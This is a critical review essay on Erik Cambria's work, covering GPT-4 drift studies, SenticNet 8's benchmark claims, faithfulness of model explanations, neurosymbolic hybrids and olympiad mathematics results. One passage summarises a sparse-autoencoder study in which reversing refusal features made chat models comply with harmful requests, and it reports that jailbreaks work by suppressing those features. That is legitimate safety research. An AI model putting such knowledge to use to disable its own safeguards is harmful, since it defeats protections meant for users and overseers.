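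The first version of the study tested whether the models could identify prime numbers, but all 500 numbers it used were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, critics also tested 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They concluded that it had only changed its guess. They also pointed out that its apparent decline at coding came from extra text that stopped the code from running directly, and that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

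Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March GPT-4 recognised about 70% of these composites, so it was not simply guessing "prime". The difference is probably because the critics had excluded numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even.

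The drop was real, but it does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 had lost an ability. The June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. It also improved on some tasks. For example, its score on questions that require combining several facts rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very hard to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

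Chen and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed, so their results don't show that gains on one task caused losses on another. The study better supports Cambria's older complaint about reproducibility, because the "same" model gave different answers to the same questions three months apart.

### What SenticNet 8 adds

SenticNet 8 has 400,000 concepts, up from 300,000. It also has a fuller definition of BUY. The old one covered only the buyer, while the new one describes both people at two moments:

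| | Before the sale (t−1) | After the sale (t0) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A owns | $ | x |
| Agent B owns | x | $ |

Cambria and colleagues compare such diagrams to musical notation, which people can read regardless of the language they speak. Including time should also help with emotions, since regret concerns the past and hope concerns the future.

The other main addition is a neural module that picks the primitive that fits the context. "Run" means different things in "run a mile" and "run a company", so a single primitive won't do for both. The system works in four steps:

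1. A language model turns the sentence into embeddings, and an attention module, a network that scores how much each word contributes to the prediction, picks out the most influential words.
2. From these, the system selects the words whose embeddings are furthest on average from their candidate primitives, on the assumption that they have the most varied meanings.
3. The new module replaces each selected word with the candidate whose embedding is closest to the word's embedding in that sentence.
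4. A neural classifier labels the rewritten sentence.

During training, the software tries several primitives for each word and gives each one a weight:

θ = β · P²

P is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label after the swap, and β is a constant. A primitive that leads to a probability of 90% gets a weight of 0.81β, and one that leads to 50% gets 0.25β. Training therefore favours primitives that help the classifier, so one with the wrong meaning but the right polarity could get as much weight as one with the right meaning.

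The design also weakens the claim that SenticNet 8 is "fully interpretable". SenticNet 7 derived polarity from a chain of definitions, but in SenticNet 8 a neural network makes the final decision. A user can see that the system replaced "purchase" with BUY, but not how the classifier then labeled the new sentence "positive". The module also compares embeddings by straight-line distance, which the 2023 paper dismisses as too basic.

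### The scores against ChatGPT

Cambria and colleagues tested SenticNet 8 on the three tasks from the first ChatGPT evaluation. The last two columns of the table compare the UAR they report for SenticNet 8 with the highest UAR possible at its accuracy, calculated from the number of items in each class.

| % | SenticNet 8 accuracy | ChatGPT accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy | SenticNet 8 UAR, printed | SenticNet 8 UAR, highest possible |
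|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | 88.80 | 85.51 | 85.07 | 88.67 | 89.0 |
| Suicidal ideation | 99.34 | 92.71 | 97.43 | 99.35 | 99.5 |
| Openness | 67.91 | 46.62 | 66.03 | 78.27 | 75.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 65.97 | 57.40 | 63.72 | 79.92 | 69.7 |
| Extraversion | 63.19 | 55.23 | 66.09 | 72.76 | 68.2 |
| Agreeableness | 67.86 | 44.86 | 67.42 | 79.93 | 75.9 |
| Neuroticism | 64.53 | 47.29 | 62.17 | 77.54 | 67.1 |

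SenticNet 8 has the highest accuracy on everything except extraversion, where RoBERTa leads. Its lead over ChatGPT on polarity is about 12 of 359 tweets, which could easily be chance. Its lead on suicidal ideation is larger, about 33 of 496 posts, but RoBERTa achieves most of the same gain over ChatGPT without any symbolic knowledge.

The printed UAR scores for personality cannot be right. On openness, an accuracy of 67.91% means about 346 correct answers out of 509, with 333 speakers in the larger class and 176 in the smaller. UAR gives both classes equal weight, so it would be highest if the system got all 176 of the smaller class right and 170 of the larger, or 51%. That gives an average of 75.5%, which is below the printed 78.27%. The scores for the other four traits fail the same check. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a different measure printed under the wrong heading,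 but the five scores are unreliable as UAR figures.

Even the sound scores give little evidence of whether symbols help. SenticNet 8 learned from labelled examples of the task, while ChatGPT had none. The ChatGPT scores also dated from early 2023, although the group had since tested GPT-4. Cambria and colleagues don't report results for the same network with and without the primitives, which would be a better test.

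In *SenticVec*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2024) came closer with a different knowledge base, which gives each word 19 sentiment scores learned from 19 labelled datasets. On the same 359 tweets, adding it to RoBERTa raised accuracy from 86.07% to 88.39%, averaged over five runs. They also trained models on tweets and tested them on reviews, where a small network that used the knowledge base without RoBERTa scored 83.32%, against 77.99% for RoBERTa alone. This seems to support Cambria's complaint that neural networks stay tied to one domain, but some of the 19 datasets contained product reviews, so the small network had learned indirectly from reviews. The knowledge base also consists of learned numbers rather than definitions like that of BUY.

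### Trust and grounding in SenticNet 8

Cambria and colleagues judge trustworthiness by two different standards. They fault ChatGPT because it is only as good as its training data and often lacks common sense, but they consider SenticNet 8, like SenticNet 7, trustworthy because its labels come with a confidence score. They wrote in the 2023 paper that such a score is pointless if a system calculates it from "the wrong parameters", but they still report no test of whether the score matches how often the system is right.

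They also say that common sense knowledge makes SenticNet 8 "more firmly grounded" than ChatGPT in the reality outside language. They state that they do not claim it understands language at a human level, or even at the level their own argument requires. They acknowledge that their test sets were small and that people still define diagrams like the one for BUY by hand. They consider the manual work manageable for sentiment, where only primitives with a positive or negative polarity need a diagram, but language in general would require an automatic method.

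Writing the diagrams by hand doesn't ground them either. In the diagram for BUY, "owns" is just another symbol, as HAVE was in earlier versions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that knowledge bases only move the problem, because their own symbols also need a connection to the world. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument might supply that connection, since the people who wrote the definitions use "buy" to refer to real purchases, but so do the people who wrote ChatGPT's training text.

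## Studying and building language models while doubting that they understand (2025 to 2026)

By 2025, language models were passing many of the tests that critics had once used against them. In *Bridging Minds and Machines*, a review of AI and cognitive science for which Cambria was the corresponding author, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept that this is true of tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In a typical test, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer, and Ben moves them to a shelf while she is out. The test-taker must say where Anna will look first. Children start to get this right at around four.

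The review cites a comparison of GPT-4 with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It had more trouble spotting a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it.

Mao and colleagues nevertheless hold that such models lack awareness and "intentional understanding". They write that tests of behaviour alone risk "conflating surface-level mimicry with genuine mental reasoning". In 2023 the group mostly listed questions that ChatGPT got wrong, but here the model answers correctly and they dispute what that proves.

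The mimicry objection is reasonable when a model could reach the right answer more easily than by reasoning. Psychologists have published false-belief stories for decades, so a model might have learned how the stories usually end. Researchers can check for this by changing the details. But Mao and colleagues don't say what result would count as genuine reasoning, so their objection applies to any behaviour.

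Other writers are similarly torn. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models*, someone praises a colleague only for always being on time. Models can infer that the speaker had nothing better to say, but the book leaves open whether this is understanding. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concludes that models can "understand" language abstractly but miss its deeper meanings because they have never felt, for example, the relief of a drink of water.

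### A warmer view of neural networks

Six months after the review, Cambria published a much more favourable account. *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (Cambria, Mao and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is displacing people from the top of the scale of intelligence, much as Copernicus displaced the Earth from the centre of the universe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is a co-author. The paper credits Cambria with the concept and the first draft, so it is better evidence of his own opinion than most of his joint work.

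They call the current technology "Intuitive AI" because neural networks "excel at modeling human intuition". As an example, they offer two absurd possibilities, that all cats are male and all dogs are female, or the reverse. Logic can't decide between them, but they say that most men in Western culture find it obvious that the dogs would be male. They attribute this to the pattern of neural activity for "dog" being more like the pattern for "man" than the one for "woman", and say that such similarities let people and neural networks see analogies. The example also shows the danger of intuition, because such an association is a stereotype, and Cambria feared stereotypes in the network that sorts CVs.

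This is hard to reconcile with what he said shortly before. The abstract of his June 2025 talk at the MIT Media Lab lists "intuitive decision-making" first among the tasks that AI still found difficult. The 2026 paper also describes two defensive reactions to AI, which are imagining a rival super-agent and denial. Denial includes "insisting that 'real' understanding remains untouched", which the 2025 review comes close to doing.

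The two papers are partly compatible. The 2026 paper defines intelligence by what a system can do and sets consciousness aside, so a model could be intelligent without being aware of anything. But the mimicry objection also applied to reasoning, and Cambria and colleagues don't explain how it fits with their new position, although they cite the review. Calling a belief a psychological defence also doesn't show that it is false.

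The paper retains some of Cambria's older concerns, calling for transparency and for studies of whether explanations help people verify an AI's answer or only make them more willing to defer to it. SenticNet would benefit from the same study. The paper also recommends "hybrid intelligence", which here means people working with AI, not neural networks working with symbols. In *AI and Cognitive Decentering*, a SciSpace webinar based on the paper, Cambria presented AI as a "cognitive collaborator" for scientists. His biography for the event still lists neurosymbolic AI first among his research interests.

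In *Intelligence is Physical*, Chen, Cambria and colleagues (2025) argue that intelligence depends on energy, matter, and the connection between sensing, thinking and moving, and is not a "purely formal or symbolic process". This fits Cambria's complaint that language models have no experience of the world, but it applies equally to SenticNet, which defines buying in logical notation.

### Are the models' explanations true?

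Evidence from inside a model might show whether it really reasons, even if its behaviour can't. Cambria has co-written two studies of such evidence with Wei Jie Yeo, also of NTU.

The first is about explanations. The fluent explanation a language model readily gives for its answer may be plausible but have little to do with how the model reached that answer. It would then only look like the explainability Cambria had asked for. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the answer.

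Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, measure faithfulness with a technique called activation patching. Suppose a model has to say whether "she drank a glass of sand" makes sense:

1. The model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers save its hidden states, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer of the network.
2. The researchers change "sand" to "water", which reverses the right answer, and run the model again.
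3. They run the changed sentence once more, but put one of the saved hidden states back in its place. If the original answer becomes more likely again, that state helped to produce it.

The effect of a hidden state is a simple difference:

effect = p(original answer, patched run) − p(original answer, changed run)

If the original answer has a probability of 10% after the change and 40% after patching, the effect is 0.3. The researchers repeat this across tokens and layers to map what mattered for the answer. They then make a second map for the explanation and compare the two by cosine similarity. A score of 100 would mean that the answer and the explanation depended on the same parts of the network in the same proportions.

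Yeo and colleagues changed the wording of the input rather than adding random noise to it, as earlier researchers had done. They found that noise left the model about equally unsure of both answers. The noise had stopped the model from understanding the task, so it revealed little about how the model normally solves it.

They tested six versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model, with 2 to 27 billion parameters (weights). Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and half were chat models that Google had also tuned to follow instructions. These are the results on one set of commonsense questions:

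| Parameters | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, tuned (%) | Faithfulness, base | Faithfulness, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42 | 58 | 13 | 25 |
| 9 billion | 58 | 76 | 18 | 39 |
| 27 billion | 68 | 76 | 34 | 37 |

The tuned models scored higher at every size, though by only three points at the largest. The prompts also differed, since only those for the base models included worked examples, three in each. Each task had just 100 questions, so small gaps in score are weak evidence of a real difference.

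All the scores in the table are well below 100, which supports Cambria's distrust of fluent explanations. But a high score wouldn't prove an explanation true, because the method shows only whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the network. They could do so even if the explanation gave the wrong reason. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can establish complete faithfulness without reverse-engineering billions of parameters.

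### What happens when a model refuses

The second study looks more closely at how models work internally. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examines how two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, refuse harmful requests. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's hidden states as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as violence or drugs.

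To find the features behind refusal, the researchers compared the models' average hidden states on harmful and harmless requests. In each layer they kept the ten features that best matched the difference, then used a faster, approximate form of patching to pick the 20 that most affected the response. When the researchers reversed these features, the models often complied with requests they would normally refuse.

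The models represent harm and refusal separately. Harm features become active first and trigger the refusal features. When the researchers suppressed the harm features in Gemma, the probability that its reply began with "I", as in "I cannot help", fell by 0.71. Suppressing random features lowered it by 0.06. In Llama the drops were 0.37 and 0.04. The study also found that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, work by suppressing particular refusal features.

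This explains the model's behaviour, and the researchers tested the explanation with interventions, but it has gaps. The features reproduce the hidden states only approximately, and a language model writes their labels. Yeo and colleagues warn that these labels can be unfaithful, so they relied on interventions to tell harm features from refusal features.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they believed single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Yeo and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the autoencoders' features more informative than neurons.

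Some people can therefore now see inside a language model. But Cambria defines interpretability by what users can understand, and these methods require access to the model's weights and considerable expertise. A rejected job applicant could follow SenticNet 7's chain from "murder" to "kill" but could do nothing with a list of active features. Knowing what individual parts of a model respond to is also much less than knowing how they all combine to produce an answer.

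### What size does and doesn't fix

Many supporters of language models expect faults to shrink as the models grow. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026), another paper Cambria co-wrote, tested this for contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour tokens that have already appeared in its input, relevant or not. For example, an unrelated mention of bananas may make "banana" a slightly more likely answer to a question about capital cities.

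The researchers found that the largest models were four times as resistant to false claims in the input as the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens. Both trends followed a power law, meaning that each doubling in size changed the tendency by about the same proportion. The researchers conclude that filtering by meaning and mechanical copying are separate behaviours, and that scale alone "reshapes" the problem rather than solving it.

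The choice of models seriously limits what the result shows. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia both date from 2023, and the largest model tested has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. Neither family had the tuning that chat models receive. The result is a good reason to test newer models for the same fault, but it isn't evidence that they have it. It also doesn't support the view that language models only copy, since the larger models got better at rejecting false claims.

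Cambria co-wrote two benchmark papers the same year, and their results were similarly mixed. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used papers from 12 scientific disciplines to test whether models could find earlier work that might inspire a new hypothesis. The models did this very well, which the researchers take as a sign that models can make novel connections. *LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Chinese law and found that even the best did worse than human lawyers.

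### Hybrids, and models without symbols

Cambria's group continued to build hybrids. *Reasoning with Trees* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model answers questions by searching a knowledge graph, a network of facts. To find where a film's director was born, the system follows one link from the film to the director and another from the director to a birthplace. Usually many links are available, so a separate trained model scores the possible steps, and a search method like those used in game-playing programs explores the promising routes further. The system beat the best existing methods by an average of 9.81% on two benchmarks, and the language model did not have to be fully retrained.

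SenticNet used a language model to build its knowledge base in advance. In this system, the model uses the knowledge while it answers. A user can check every fact along the route but can't see why the system selected that route, because neural networks still make the choice.

*CEREBRAL* (2026) applies the hybrid idea to recognising emotions from several kinds of signal. Neural networks process the signals, and a logic program draws conclusions using rules based on the Hourglass of Emotions, the classification scheme that SenticNet uses. The system produces a complete logical proof for its conclusions and consistently beats purely neural systems on several datasets. It also gives calibrated estimates of its uncertainty, which address a weakness of SenticNet's confidence scores. However, a valid proof can still lead to the wrong emotion if a network misreads a signal, for example by mistaking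 a grimace for a smile.

Other projects have no symbolic part. Cambria and 29 co-authors wrote *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces two open language models for 11 languages used in Southeast Asia, including Thai, Burmese and Khmer. The team took existing models from Meta and Google, trained them further on text in these languages, tuned them to follow instructions and merged several versions. The resulting models were the best available for the region's languages. Cambria's 2023 survey had noted that ChatGPT's common sense weakened outside English. *SEA-LION* addressed poor coverage of these languages with more text and tuning rather than a knowledge base.

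### What counts as neurosymbolic

AI's progress in mathematics is hard for a critic of neural networks to explain. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Both models reached a gold-medal score and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had together solved four of that year's six problems. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks each step.

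One reading of this is that statistical learning went much further than its critics expected. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, that methods based on large amounts of data and computing power keep outperforming methods that build in human knowledge. He still thought so in November 2025, when Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* quoted him as saying that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". In the same article, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes a milder position, suggesting that statistics may be precise enough for tasks that seemed to require manipulating symbols.

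The other reading is that a neural network joined to a symbolic checker is a hybrid, so a system like AlphaProof supports the neurosymbolic side. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, reject the idea that "scaling is all you need" and describe neurosymbolic AI as a "broad church". Scientific American's examples of neurosymbolic AI range from the chess program Stockfish, which combines a neural network with a tree of legal moves, to language models that solve problems by writing and running Python code. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad geometry, learned from problems generated by a symbolic program.

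If all of these count as neurosymbolic, so does any chatbot that can run code, and almost no future success could be evidence against the neurosymbolic view. It seems more useful to ask what the symbolic part contributed. It contributed a great deal in AlphaProof, because Google DeepMind trained the system by rewarding proofs that Lean accepted, so the symbolic part shaped what the network learned. But the 2025 models scored higher while working in ordinary language, which favours Sutton's reading.

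AlphaProof is also a different kind of hybrid from Cambria's, because Lean checks whether reasoning is correct, while SenticNet supplies everyday knowledge that people partly wrote by hand. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, doubts that the second approach can work in general. She told Scientific American that Cyc, a project that has collected more than 25 million commonsense rules since 1984, was "trying to turn common sense into math", which she called "almost surely a bad idea". Everyday rules have too many exceptions. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025), written by supporters of hybrids, also moves away from hand-written programs. It argues that large models can now do the recognition, so the open problem is getting systems to choose the symbols and the program themselves.

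Symbolic reasoning can still greatly reduce the amount of training data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, who works with Kaelbling, built a system in which a neural network recognises objects and a symbolic program reasons about where they are. She told Scientific American that a purely neural system would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while hers needs a tenth as many. This is good evidence for Cambria's complaint that purely statistical models depend too much on training data, though it comes from a narrow task with clear rules.

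The olympiad results count most strongly against Cambria's older suggestion that AI only looks intelligent. They bear less on common sense, or on whether a model knows what an apple is, because mathematics depends little on experience of the physical world. Formal checking also offers a kind of trust that he had not emphasised, since people can rely on a proof that Lean has accepted without understanding how AlphaProof works. This is possible because mathematicians agree on exactly what counts as a valid step. There is no such agreement about whether a review is sarcastic or an employer has judged a CV fairly.
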